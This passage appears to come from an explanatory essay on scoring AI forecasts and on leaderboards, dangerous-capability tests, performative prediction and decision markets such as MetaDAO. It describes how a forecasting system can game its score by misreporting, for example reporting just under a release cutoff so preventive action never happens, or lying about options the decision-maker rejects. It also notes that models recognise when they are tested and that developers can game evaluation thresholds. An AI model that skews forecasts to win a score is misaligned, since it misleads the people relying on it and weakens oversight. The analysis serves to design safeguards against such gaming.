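| Entry | Error on the hidden answers | Error needed for a new best | Published best |
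|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3% | Any | 20% |
| 2 | 19.4% | Below 19% | 20% |
| 3 | 18.7% | Below 19% | 19% |
| 4 | 18.2% | Below 18% | 19% |
| 5 | 17.6% | Below 18% | 18% |

After the second entry, the team learns only that it hasn't improved by enough, not whether the entry was slightly better than the first or much worse. Because each improvement must exceed one point, the published best can change only about 100 times, even if the team submits a million entries. This limits how much the team can learn about the hidden answers. Blum and Hardt used this limit to bound the number of ways a contest could unfold, and then the chance of a misleading score in any of them.

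They proved that with *k* entries, *n* hidden answers and a suitable margin, the published best is very likely to differ from the true error rate of the best entry so far by no more than a constant times

(log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3).

This holds even if the participant chooses each entry after seeing all the earlier feedback. Kaggle usually published a precise score for every entry, and under that rule the error could grow in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). With 4,000 hidden answers, raising the number of entries from ten to 1,000 makes that error ten times as large but raises the Ladder's bound by only about 13%. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log *k* / *n*), so the Ladder may not be the best possible rule.

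The guarantee is loose for tests of ordinary size. With 4,000 hidden answers and 1,000 entries, Blum and Hardt's formula guarantees only, with 95% confidence, that the published best score is within about 22 percentage points of the true value, even with the most favourable margin. The Ladder did much better when they simulated a participant who combined random guesses that happened to score well. On a Kaggle-style leaderboard with 4,000 hidden answers, the combination looked far better than chance, but it was still wrong about half the time on another 8,000. The Ladder's published score had only a small bias.

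For this test they used a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. It compares two entries answer by answer, calculates the standard deviation of the differences and divides it by √*n* to get the margin. When two entries make nearly the same mistakes, the margin is small, so the Ladder can detect a modest but consistent improvement. They also replayed 1,785 entries from 200 teams in a real Kaggle contest. The Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle, and the few differences weren't statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the replay showed that the Ladder does no harm when it isn't needed.

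The leaderboard's guarantee covers only the best score so far, so a team can't use the leaderboard to find out how good its other entries are. The guarantee also holds only if the hidden questions are a random sample of the kind of questions that matter. For example, a forecasting system could do well on the grain agency's old questions but fail on new ones after trade policy changes.

The usual version also assumes that each team has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of hidden answers needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls. To avoid this assumption, Blum and Hardt suggest running a separate Ladder for each rank instead of each team. But no leaderboard can control tests that developers run privately on their own questions.

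### Tests of dangerous capabilities

A developer wants a high score on a leaderboard but a low one on a test of whether its model could help someone build a weapon. Taking the highest score from repeated attempts can be the right rule for the weapons test, because a real attacker could also try many times and needs only one success.

Suppose a model's true score is 61, the danger threshold is 60, and each test has an independent random error with a standard deviation of three points. A single test gives a score below 60 about 37% of the time. If the developer runs three tests and can report the lowest score, it can report one below 60 about 75% of the time. If the highest score counts, the model passes as safe only when all three scores are below 60, which happens about 5% of the time. Counting the highest score also causes more false alarms. A model with a true score of 55 has about a 5%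 chance of reaching 60 in one test and a 14% chance of doing so at least once in three.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly treats the result of any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people may later find better ways to use it. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves. Before releasing a model that might reach a new danger level, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the scores with "indicative thresholds" chosen in advance. A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

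An internal advisory group considers the scores along with other evidence, such as tests by experts, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The developer therefore gains less from a slightly lower score than it would under an automatic cutoff, but the people making these judgments also have a stake in the release.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, adds safety margins. For example, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold even when it had no direct evidence of this, because it couldn't rule it out. This makes a borderline score less useful to a developer that wants to avoid extra safeguards.

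In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its model Astra came close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, because it hadn't yet specified the safeguards such a model would need, so the timing is less suspicious than it looks. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that further tests had led it to classify Astra more strictly, as meeting the Critical threshold.

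Google DeepMind also leaves room below its thresholds. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* called for early-warning tests with a safety buffer to cover the time between rounds of testing. The company later said that it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026, it updated its announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025) to add "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

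Anthropic relies less on thresholds for particular scores. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company can't yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. One of these thresholds concerns whether AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and the chief executive and another senior official usually decide whether the assessment is adequate.

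When no single score determines whether a model has crossed a threshold, the threshold is hard to game by a point or two, but the result is also hard for outsiders to check. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later.

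Developers also largely choose when to release a model, and so set their own deadline for testing it. They can use this freedom to be cautious. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. But a developer that chooses its own date can also wait for a favourable result. An outside body with a fixed schedule would prevent this.

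### When to test

A single test before release is the cheapest option and comes while the developer can still withhold the model from the public, but it can't catch problems that appear only in longer use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff access to a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways the existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests before restoring limited access.

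A model can also be dangerous inside the company before its release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* therefore argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain advanced training runs.

Scheduled retests can detect later changes, but the threshold for action has to allow for changes between tests. Suppose a model's score on a dangerous task rises by two points a month, and the developer must have safeguards ready when it reaches 60. If the developer tests every three months, it should start building them at 54, because the score could rise six points before the next test. If it tests every six months, it should start at 48. The threshold should be lower still to allow for random errors in the scores and the time needed to build the safeguards.

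Fixed test dates also leave long gaps between tests, so developers need to test again when something important changes. Anthropic combines its regular reports with extra analyses, for example when it publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models, and may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risks have changed. OpenAI's approach is less demanding than a full retest every six months. Both companies still decide for themselves which changes are significant.

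Unannounced tests give a developer a reason to keep its safeguards working all the time. Suppose a safeguard costs $10,000 a day to run and an inspector checks it once every 90 days. If the developer knows the date, it can save $890,000 by running the safeguard only on that day. If the inspector draws the date at random, every day without the safeguard adds a 1/90 chance of failing the inspection. Any penalty above $900,000 then makes it cheaper to leave the safeguard on. Like random auction endings, unannounced tests work only if the developer can't predict the date.

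There is little direct evidence on how well unannounced tests work for AI models. Recent models often recognise that they are being tested, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations. This makes any repeated score weaker evidence of how they ordinarily behave. An outside tester also needs continuous access to the models a company uses internally. Otherwise it has to ask for access first, which alerts the company to the test.

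The grain agency can arrange this more easily, because its AI system already answers a question every day. The contract can state that the agency will add new test questions on randomly chosen days, that the developer must report any change to the system, and that every result will count.

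## Forecasts that change what they predict

The agency releases grain to prevent shortages, so the AI system's forecast can affect whether one happens. Most of the examples so far left out this effect. If a forecast of 70% leads to a release that prevents a shortage, the forecast looks bad even though the warning was useful. A high forecast could also cause a shortage by starting panic buying. In both cases, a forecaster who wants a good score has some power over the outcome.

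A forecast that influences what it predicts is a *performative prediction*. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people who read a public forecast may make it false. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a correct forecast can still exist. The forecaster has to find a number that is right after everyone has reacted to it. This number is a *fixed point*, where *p* = *f*(*p*) and *f*(*p*) is the true probability of the event after the forecaster announces *p*.

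Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a version for machine learning. Let *θ* stand for a model's settings, *D*(*θ*) for the data that result when an institution uses the model, and ℓ(*z*; *θ*) for the model's loss on a case *z*. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it helps to create:

PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

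A model is *performatively optimal* if no other settings have a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other settings would do better on the data that this model produced:

E[ℓ(*z*; *θ*)] ≤ E[ℓ(*z*; *θ′*)] for every *θ′*, with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*) on both sides.

A model can be optimal partly because it makes the world easier to predict, while a stable model only has to fit the world as it is after people respond. For a single probability and a strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only the true probability earns the best expected score), the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. They are also the honest ones, because the forecaster still believes the number after allowing for its influence.

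### A bank that might fail

Suppose an AI system publishes a forecast *p* of the chance that a bank will fail. Some depositors read it and withdraw their money, so the true chance is 0.2 + 0.5*p*. The only honest forecast is 40%, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. But the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is

(0.2 + 0.5*p*)(1 − *p*)² + (0.8 − 0.5*p*)*p*² = 0.2 + 0.1*p*,

so the best report is zero.

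| Forecast | True chance of failure | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.30 |

A forecaster can normally change only the squared-error part of this score, not the part that comes from the event's own uncertainty, *f*(1 − *f*). Here, a false report of zero adds 0.04 in error but lowers the uncertainty part from 0.24 to 0.16.

This lie happens to help the depositors, because it halves the chance of failure. But suppose the bank is a little weaker and the true chance is 0.3 + 0.5*p*. The honest forecast is now 60%, the expected score is 0.3 − 0.1*p*, and the best report is 100%, which raises the chance of failure to 80%. The scoring rule rewards reports that make the outcome more predictable, whether they help or harm the bank.

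These examples are not unusual. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that when people's responses vary smoothly and randomly, the best-scoring report is almost never an honest forecast between 0% and 100%. For the Brier score, a best report between those extremes satisfies

*p* − *f*(*p*) = *f′*(*p*) × (*p* − ½),

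where *f′*(*p*) is how fast the true probability moves as the forecast moves. The error disappears only if the forecast has no influence at that point or happens to be exactly 50%.

There can also be several honest forecasts of the same event. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a possible bank run for which 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points, meaning that each forecast would be accurate if it were made. Honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected Brier score of 0.09, so a system choosing between them by score has no reason to prefer 10%, even though the bank would probably survive after that forecast.

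### When the forecast triggers an action

Now suppose a grain shortage is 60% likely if the agency keeps its grain in the warehouse and 5% likely if it releases the grain. The agency releases it whenever the forecast is at least 50%. No honest forecast exists, because the true chance is 60% after any forecast below 50% and 5% after any forecast of 50% or more. The fixed-point theorems don't apply here because they require a response that changes continuously, and the agency's response jumps at the cutoff.

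The best-scoring report is exactly 50%, which does no better than a forecaster with no evidence.

The result is worse with the agency's usual cutoff of 60%. Suppose a shortage is 70% likely without a release and 5% likely with one.

| Report | Agency's decision | True chance of a shortage | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Keep the grain | 70% | 0.63 |
| 59.9% | Keep the grain | 70% | 0.22 |
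| 60% | Release it | 5% | 0.35 |
| 70% | Release it | 5% | 0.47 |

A system that cares only about its score reports just under 60%, so the agency never releases the grain. If the cutoff were 40%, the best report would be exactly 40%, and the agency would always release it. A report above 50% scores better if the event happens, and a report below 50% scores better if it doesn't. A high cutoff therefore gives such a system a reason to avoid triggering preventive action.

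The agency can make an honest forecast possible again by responding gradually. In the earlier case, where a shortage is 60% likely without a release, if the agency releases its grain with probability *p* when the forecast is *p*, the true chance of a shortage becomes 0.6 − 0.55*p*. The honest forecast is then about 38.7%. The best-scoring report is about 41.7%, which is only 4.6 points above the true chance of 37.1% that it produces. But the agency now keeps its grain more than half the time, although a release would almost eliminate the risk.

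### What a different scoring rule can achieve

Oesterheld and colleagues also calculated how dishonest the best report can be. Let *L* be the most that the true probability can move for each point the forecast moves. With two outcomes and the Brier score, the error is at most *L* times the report's distance from 50%, so it cannot exceed *L*/2. For the bank, *L* is 0.5, so the error could be up to 25 points, and it was 20. If *L* is less than 1, there is only one fixed point, and the best report's distance from it is at most *L*/(1 − *L*) times the report's distance from 50%. For the bank, that distance could be up to 50 points, and it was 40. If the true probability jumps at a sharp cutoff, *L* is not finite and neither limit applies.

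They then simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated linear responses to the forecast. The distance between the best report and the true probabilities, which combines the errors in all five, averaged 0.10, with a median of about 0.08. These simulations assume a forecaster who knows exactly how the world will respond, so they measure the incentive to misreport, not how real systems behave.

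With two outcomes and a known limit on *L*, a special scoring rule can make the error as small as the institution likes. For the bank, the system could receive the following score, where higher is better:

- e^(50*p*) × (1.02 − *p*) if the bank fails
- e^(50*p*) × (0.02 − *p*) if it doesn't.

This is a proper scoring rule for ordinary events. In the bank example, the best report under it is 42%, which makes the true chance 41%, so the error falls from 20 points to one. The rule works because the penalty for an error grows so quickly with the forecast that the gain from influencing the event is too small to make a large error worthwhile. But this rapid growth also makes the rule impractical. The same small error is penalized about 4,900 times as heavily when the true chance is 67% as when it is 50%, so a system trained on this score might hardly learn to forecast moderate risks. Oesterheld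 and colleagues proved that every rule with this kind of guarantee has the same defect, and that it gets exponentially worse as the permitted error shrinks.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. If the agency asks whether there will be no shortage, a mild one or a severe one, some dishonesty can remain profitable under any such rule. When the forecast's influence is small, the possible size of that dishonesty grows at least in proportion to the influence.

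*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits. An expert is penalized if an audit finds that she misreported, and larger lies are more likely to be caught. The bank example fits Chan's model of "drift", in which the true probability moves partway toward the forecast. If the average penalty is 0.5 × (*p* − 0.4)² Brier points, the system's best report rises from zero to 30%. If the penalty is ten times as large, the best report rises to 39%. It never quite reaches 40%, because a very small lie adds almost nothing to the average penalty but still slightly improves the score.

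Chan proposes paying the expert a fixed salary instead of paying for accuracy. If her report then affects only her risk of failing an audit, honesty is her best strategy. This requires auditors who can recognise a false forecast, which is difficult without already knowing the true probability. Chan also considers it unclear how to penalise an algorithm in this way. The agency could more easily apply the scheme to the developer, by paying the developer a fixed fee and keeping the right to inspect the system's records.

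Chan's definition of honesty causes a further problem when people react against a forecast. In another of Chan's models, supporters of a candidate with an 80% chance of winning stay at home if they hear that number, and the chance drops to about 69%. Chan counts 80% as the honest report because it was the probability before the announcement, but it will mislead a campaign that relies on it.

### A separate forecast for each option

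The agency can ask for two numbers instead of the overall chance of a shortage: the chance if it releases the grain and the chance if it doesn't. In the example with no honest forecast, the answers are 5% and 60%, and both remain true whatever the agency decides. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that a correct forecast exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action it is conditional on. Without further assumptions about how people respond, this condition is also necessary to guarantee that a correct forecast exists. The condition fails if families start hoarding rice when they read "60% without a release", and the hoarding can make the 60% wrong.

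The system might not give an honest forecast even when one exists. Suppose the agency must send food by road or by river, and it will choose the route with the higher forecast chance of arriving on time. The true chances are 50% by road and 25% by river. If the system reports both honestly, the agency uses the road, and the system's expected Brier score is 0.25. If it reports 20% for the road and still reports 25% for the river, the agency uses the river, and the system's expected score improves to about 0.19. The agency never uses the road, so nobody finds out that the road forecast was false.

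Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary proper scoring rules can't prevent this in general, and proposed two alternatives. One is to reward the forecaster according to how well the agency's choice turns out, plus a small bonus for accuracy. The agency has to put a value on every result and know the smallest possible gap in expected value between two options. If the bonus is larger than that gap, the forecaster could gain by steering the agency to a worse but more predictable option.

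The other alternative is to score only the forecast's error and ignore how uncertain the event was. This requires several outcomes under the same forecast. Suppose the system gives one forecast *r* for *n* similar districts, and a share *s* of them have shortages. Its penalty is

(*s* − *r*)² − *s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1).

The subtraction removes the part of the gap due to chance, so the average penalty equals the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability. The system then gains nothing by making shortages easier to predict. But this works only if the districts' outcomes are independent of one another, and it can't be applied to a national shortage, which happens only once.

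### Setting forecasters against each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes asking at least two forecasters about every option and scoring each on how much better she does than the others. If one of them steers the agency to an option that is easier to predict, everyone's raw score improves equally, so she gains nothing.

In the example with two routes, suppose one forecaster again reports 20% for the road and her rival reports 50%. The agency acts on the more favourable forecast for each route, so it uses the road, and the liar does worse than her rival. Exaggerating the river's chances fails too. If she reports 60% for the river and her rival reports 25%, the agency uses the river and her rival wins. Hudson proved that in every equilibrium of this contest, the agency chooses its preferred option and all the forecasters are honest about it. They have less reason to be honest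 about options the agency rejects. Hudson also proved that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum scoring can guarantee this.

The same method works in the bank example. Suppose two systems publish forecasts and depositors respond to the average. If one system reports 40% and the other reports *x*, the other's expected advantage is −½(*x* − 0.4)², which is highest when it also reports 40%.

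Hudson's proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, which is its main weakness. If a forecaster knows more than her rival about the river but not about the road, she may still gain by steering the agency to the river, where she can beat him by more. Hudson lists forecasters having different information as a problem for future work. The agency might avoid this problem by running two copies of one AI system, but the copies would also share any mistakes.

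Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an invented world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Training rewarded the networks for both accuracy and influence on the decision. Without competition, their forecasts for the chosen actions improved the most, but their accuracy across all actions rose early and then fell sharply, and the decisions based on their forecasts stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both accuracy and decisions continued to improve. Zero-sum training could also remove manipulation that a network had already learned, and one version did this faster than ending the reward for influence.

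### Retraining on the results

A developer can also train the system in a way that avoids rewarding influence. Suppose the developer records how often banks fail after the system's current forecast, trains the system to match that rate, and repeats the process. If the first forecast for the bank is zero, the next ones are 20%, 30%, 35% and 37.5%, approaching the honest 40%. At each step, the developer treats the outcomes as given and trains the system only to give the forecast that would have fitted them best.

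Perdomo and colleagues call this *repeated risk minimization*. They proved that it converges to a single stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. For a single probability scored with the Brier score, their condition is that *L* is less than 1. They also give an extreme example of the cutoff problem, in which retrained forecasts alternate between 0% and 100% forever. When the grain agency uses a 50% cutoff for releasing grain, the forecasts alternate between 60% and 5%, so it releases grain every second season.

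A gradual response doesn't always solve this. The lottery discussed under thresholds raised the chance of a release from zero to 100% as the forecast rose from 50% to 70%. If a shortage is 60% likely without a release and 5% likely with one, the honest forecast is about 52.7%. Between 50% and 70%, each extra point in the forecast lowers the true chance of a shortage by 2.75 points, so with repeated retraining the forecast overshoots and ends up alternating between 60% and 32.5%. In this example, the developer can fix the problem by moving the forecast only a fifth of the way toward each new result.

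Each round also needs enough data to estimate the true chance, and the agency may see only one outcome a season. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) studies this harder case, in which examples arrive one at a time. Data that an institution has already influenced can also mislead. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) cites a medical model that predicted a lower risk of pneumonia for asthma patients. These patients had done well because doctors treated them more aggressively, so the prediction would have become wrong if a hospital had relied on it to give them less care.

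Stable forecasts can also score badly. If the bank's chance of failure is 0.1 + 0.8*p*, retraining converges to a forecast of 50%. That forecast is honest, but its expected score is 0.25, the worst of any report. A false forecast of zero would score 0.10 and reduce the chance of failure to 10%. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes the same phenomenon in a more general setting, where methods that search for stable models converge to the one with the highest performative risk.

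Perdomo shows that randomisation can make forecasts pass broad tests of accuracy even when the response has a sharp cutoff. Suppose the agency releases grain once the forecast reaches 50%, and the system reports 49.9% on 82% of occasions and 50% on the rest. Shortages then happen about 50% of the time overall, as predicted. But they happen 60% of the time after a forecast of 49.9% and 5% of the time after a forecast of 50%, so an analyst who checked the two forecasts separately would notice the problem. The agency also learns almost nothing from the forecasts. Perdomo proves that forecasts can pass much stricter tests while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

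A pilot scheme can also give false reassurance. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies forecasts that affect both the people in a sample and the wider population. In the worst case, the sample fulfils the forecasts while the population does the opposite. *Performative Learning Theory* shows a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it, although retraining on the distorted sample can sometimes improve the guarantees on how well results generalise to the population.

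### Who adapts faster

People respond to a forecasting system over weeks or months, and the developer may retrain it in the meantime. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that how fast each side adapts relative to the other determines which one has to anticipate the other's response.

If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers study it and write messages that get through. The filter's designer has to anticipate this, as the bank did when it raised its cutoff for loans. If the filter instead retrains every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the spammers have to choose messages that will do well after the filter has adapted. Zrnic and colleagues call the slower designer "proactive" and the faster one "reactive". If the difference in speed is large enough and both sides learn sensibly, each arrangement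 settles into its own equilibrium.

People can exploit fast retraining, so it isn't necessarily safer. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-hailing drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then logged back on. Similarly, if the grain agency's system retrained every night on market deliveries, merchants could hold back grain for a week to change its forecasts.

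Letting the public move first can still be better for everyone. Zrnic and colleagues proved this for logistic regression, a standard classification method, when people can change their features but not their true outcomes. That assumption fails when the forecast changes the outcome, so the result may not apply to bank runs or grain shortages.

### Thirty forecasts from one system

Averaging forecasts over a month makes manipulation more expensive for the miller, but not for a system that issues all 30 forecasts itself.

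Suppose depositors respond to the average of 30 daily forecasts, so the bank's chance of failure is 0.2 plus half that average. If 30 separate forecasters supply one forecast each, each controls a thirtieth of the average. If they care only about their own scores, their best report is about 39.7%, close to the honest 40%. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly found that the price in a prediction market is close to a fixed point when every trader is small. But if one system issues all 30 forecasts and tries to improve its total score, it should report zero every day, just as it would if there were only one forecast.

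The developer's training method therefore matters more than the length of the window. If training improves each day's score separately and treats the other 29 forecasts as fixed, one system behaves like 30 small forecasters. If training rewards the total score for the month, the system has an incentive to use the combined influence of all 30 forecasts. Early forecasts may also change later events, so a system could accept a bad score on day one to make the next 29 days more predictable.

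Using many AI systems helps only if they are separate. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) ran simulated markets with ten language-model traders on 50 questions. The traders were unanimously right or unanimously wrong more often than independent traders would have been. If the errors of ten forecasters have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging their forecasts reduces random error only about as much as averaging those of 1.8 independent forecasters. Shared errors don't prove that systems would coordinate to influence an outcome, but if one developer trains all ten on their combined score, they have the same incentive to influence it as a single system would.

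### Do AI systems learn to influence outcomes?

The best-scoring report matters in practice only if training can produce it. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that the result depends on the training method. If the developer adjusts each forecast to fit the outcome that followed, training tends toward fixed points. If the system tries many forecasts and training strengthens the highest-scoring ones, as in many reinforcement-learning methods, it tends toward performative optimality, because the scores reflect each forecast's effect on the world.

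Krueger and colleagues tested this distinction in 2020 with very simple programs. In one test, a program had to predict two random numbers, and the best prediction for both was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became easier to predict in the next round. Programs trained in the ordinary way almost never learned to do this. The researchers then kept the same scoring rule but added *population-based training*, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. The programs now often made predictions that scored worse in one round but led to a better score later, especially when the population was large.

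In another test, a program played a game in which it could take a small reward now or give up some of it to increase its next reward. The researchers set the learning method to consider only the current reward. But in three of five runs with Q-learning, the program kept giving up some of its current reward 80–90% of the time. It had tended to repeat its actions, so it associated this choice with the higher rewards that its previous choice had produced.

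Moving learners between copies of the environment mostly solved the problem in these tests, because a learner no longer benefited from its own earlier sacrifice. It did not work well in a simulated news service, where recommendations changed what users liked and who kept using the service. Population-based training made the news system accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Compared with ordinary training at equal accuracy, it caused more change only above about 60% accuracy, which suggests that weaker systems couldn't exploit the opportunity.

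Hudson's experiment is more recent and deals directly with forecasts, but it too used small networks, and it deliberately included the effect of each forecast in the training signal. Together, these experiments show that AI systems can learn to influence outcomes when training rewards it. They don't show how often this happens in the language models that now make forecasts. There seems to be no published experiment in which such a model, trained on live outcomes, learned to change real events to improve its score.

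Most current training gives a system little opportunity to influence the outcomes it forecasts. A system that learns from old Polymarket questions can't change their answers. The opportunity arises when a developer trains a system on live questions and people act on its forecasts before the answers are known. Hudson also warns that a system trained only on past events could behave differently once it knows that it can influence the outcome. A capable language model might work out from the agency's published rules that a forecast of 59.9% would avoid a release. Tests on old questions can't show whether it would use this knowledge.

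The agency can at least measure how much the forecasts influence outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes intervention tests to detect such influence. For example, the agency could publish forecasts in some randomly chosen districts and keep them private in others, then compare how often shortages occur. If publication makes no difference, ordinary scoring is safe from this problem. If it does, the agency should ask for a separate forecast for each action and pay the developer a fixed fee.

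## Markets whose prices make the decision

The grain agency could also get its forecast for each option from a market. Suppose it opens trading in two contracts that each pay $1 if there is a shortage. The first counts only if the agency releases its grain, and the second counts only if it doesn't. If the first trades at 5 cents and the second at 60 cents, traders think a release would cut the chance of a shortage from 60% to 5%, and the agency releases the grain. This is a *decision market*, whose prices determine which option an institution takes.

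The economist Robin Hanson proposed governing whole societies this way in his original paper, *Shall We Vote on Values But Bet on Beliefs?*, which his *Merkle's Futarchy* dates to 2000. He called the system *futarchy*. People would elect representatives to define and measure success, and speculators would bet on which policies achieve it.

Once the agency releases its grain, nobody can find out whether keeping it would have led to a shortage. The market therefore cancels every trade in the contract on keeping the grain and refunds the money. This lets people trade on what would happen under each option without worrying about which one the agency will choose. But as *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out, a manipulator also pays nothing for setting a false price on the option the agency rejects.

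### Lying about the option that loses

Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that even a trader with no stake in the decision can gain from this. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) give an example in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*. A company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever is more likely to make a profit according to the market's prices. Those prices give solar a 67% chance and wind 40%. The last trader knows solar's true chance is only 33%, and she thinks the 40% for wind is right. The market pays traders for improving on the previous forecast, and the improvement can be measured in Brier points.

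If she corrects the solar forecast honestly, the company chooses wind. The market cancels her solar trade, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she also reports that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and her correction earns an expected 0.11 points. Nobody tests her false forecast for wind, and the company has a 33% chance of a profit instead of 40%.

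The single forecaster who misled the agency about the road and the river had a similar incentive. In a market, a trader gains most by steering the decision toward the option that other traders have misjudged most.

### Giving every option a chance

Chen and colleagues solve this by giving every option some chance of being chosen and dividing the payment by that chance. Suppose the company chooses the market's favourite 90% of the time and the other option 10%. The table shows what the last trader now expects to earn, in Brier points.

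| Her report | Chance of solar | From the solar forecast | From the wind forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar 33%, wind 40% (honest) | 10% | 0.1 × 0.11 / 0.1 = 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Solar 33%, wind 0% | 90% | 0.9 × 0.11 / 0.9 = 0.11 | 0.1 × (−0.16) / 0.1 = −0.16 | −0.05 |

She earns the same from her solar forecast whichever option she steers the company toward, and lying about wind now costs her money. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If any question might be graded, and the assistant gives more weight to questions that are less likely to be picked, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

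They also proved that a market can't guarantee this kind of honesty unless every option has some chance, however small, of being chosen, because traders have no reason to be accurate about an option the company will never take.

**To keep forecasts honest, the institution must sometimes choose the worse option.** If the grain agency follows the market 90% of the time, the overall chance of a shortage rises from 5% to 10.5%. Following the market 99% of the time lowers that chance to about 5.6%, but the agency then has to multiply payments by 100 when the draw picks the worse option, so a trader who made an honest mistake could owe a very large sum. Officials also have to obey the draw, because traders lose their incentive to be honest about the other option if they expect officials to release the grain anyway.

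The proof also assumes that traders care only about what the market pays them for their current forecast. A miller who gains $100,000 from a release might accept a smaller loss on a false forecast. As an alternative that needs no random choices, Chen and colleagues suggest paying a single expert by results, much as Boeken and colleagues proposed. The agency then gives up the market's main advantage, which is combining what many people know.

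### How MetaDAO works

MetaDAO has used futarchy with real money since November 2023. It is a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), meaning that programs on a blockchain control its funds. It measures success by the price of its token, META, so a proposal passes if traders expect META to be worth sufficiently more with the proposal than without it.

A trader who deposits $100 receives 100 "pass" dollars and 100 "fail" dollars. She can spend the pass dollars on pass META. If the proposal passes, her pass META becomes ordinary META and her fail dollars become worthless. If the proposal fails, her pass META becomes worthless, but her 100 fail dollars become real dollars again, as if she had never traded in the pass market.

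According to Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World*, trading normally lasts three days, and the time-weighted average price of pass META must end at least 3% above that of fail META. An earlier version allowed five days and required a 5% margin. Reflexivity Research's *MetaDAO Overview* describes a further protection for organisations that use the system, which lets the price that enters the average move by only a set amount each minute, typically 1–5% of the market price. This is much like the limit suggested for Uniswap.

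The best-known attempt to buy a decision came early in MetaDAO's history, when Ben Hawkins proposed to buy $50,000 worth of META from the organisation at less than the market price. Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO* quotes a founder known as Proph3t as saying that Hawkins spent $250,000 trying to move the markets. Some of the bids offered twice META's current price, conditional on the proposal passing. Other traders gladly sold at that price, since they could buy back twice as many tokens if the proposal passed. The proposal failed.

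The failure probably cost Hawkins much less than $250,000, because the system returns whatever people spend in the pass market when a proposal fails. Only losses in the fail market would have been permanent. Hawkins may also have been partly testing the system, since no discount on $50,000 of tokens could justify losing $250,000, and MetaDAO's draft FAQ links to an article by Hawkins about stress-testing it. The case shows that traders will bet against an obvious manipulator, but it is weaker evidence of how they would respond to a subtle one.

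Traders also rejected a February 2024 proposal by the investment firm Pantera Capital to acquire tokens, as Blockworks' *MetaDAO is making markets into its government* reported.

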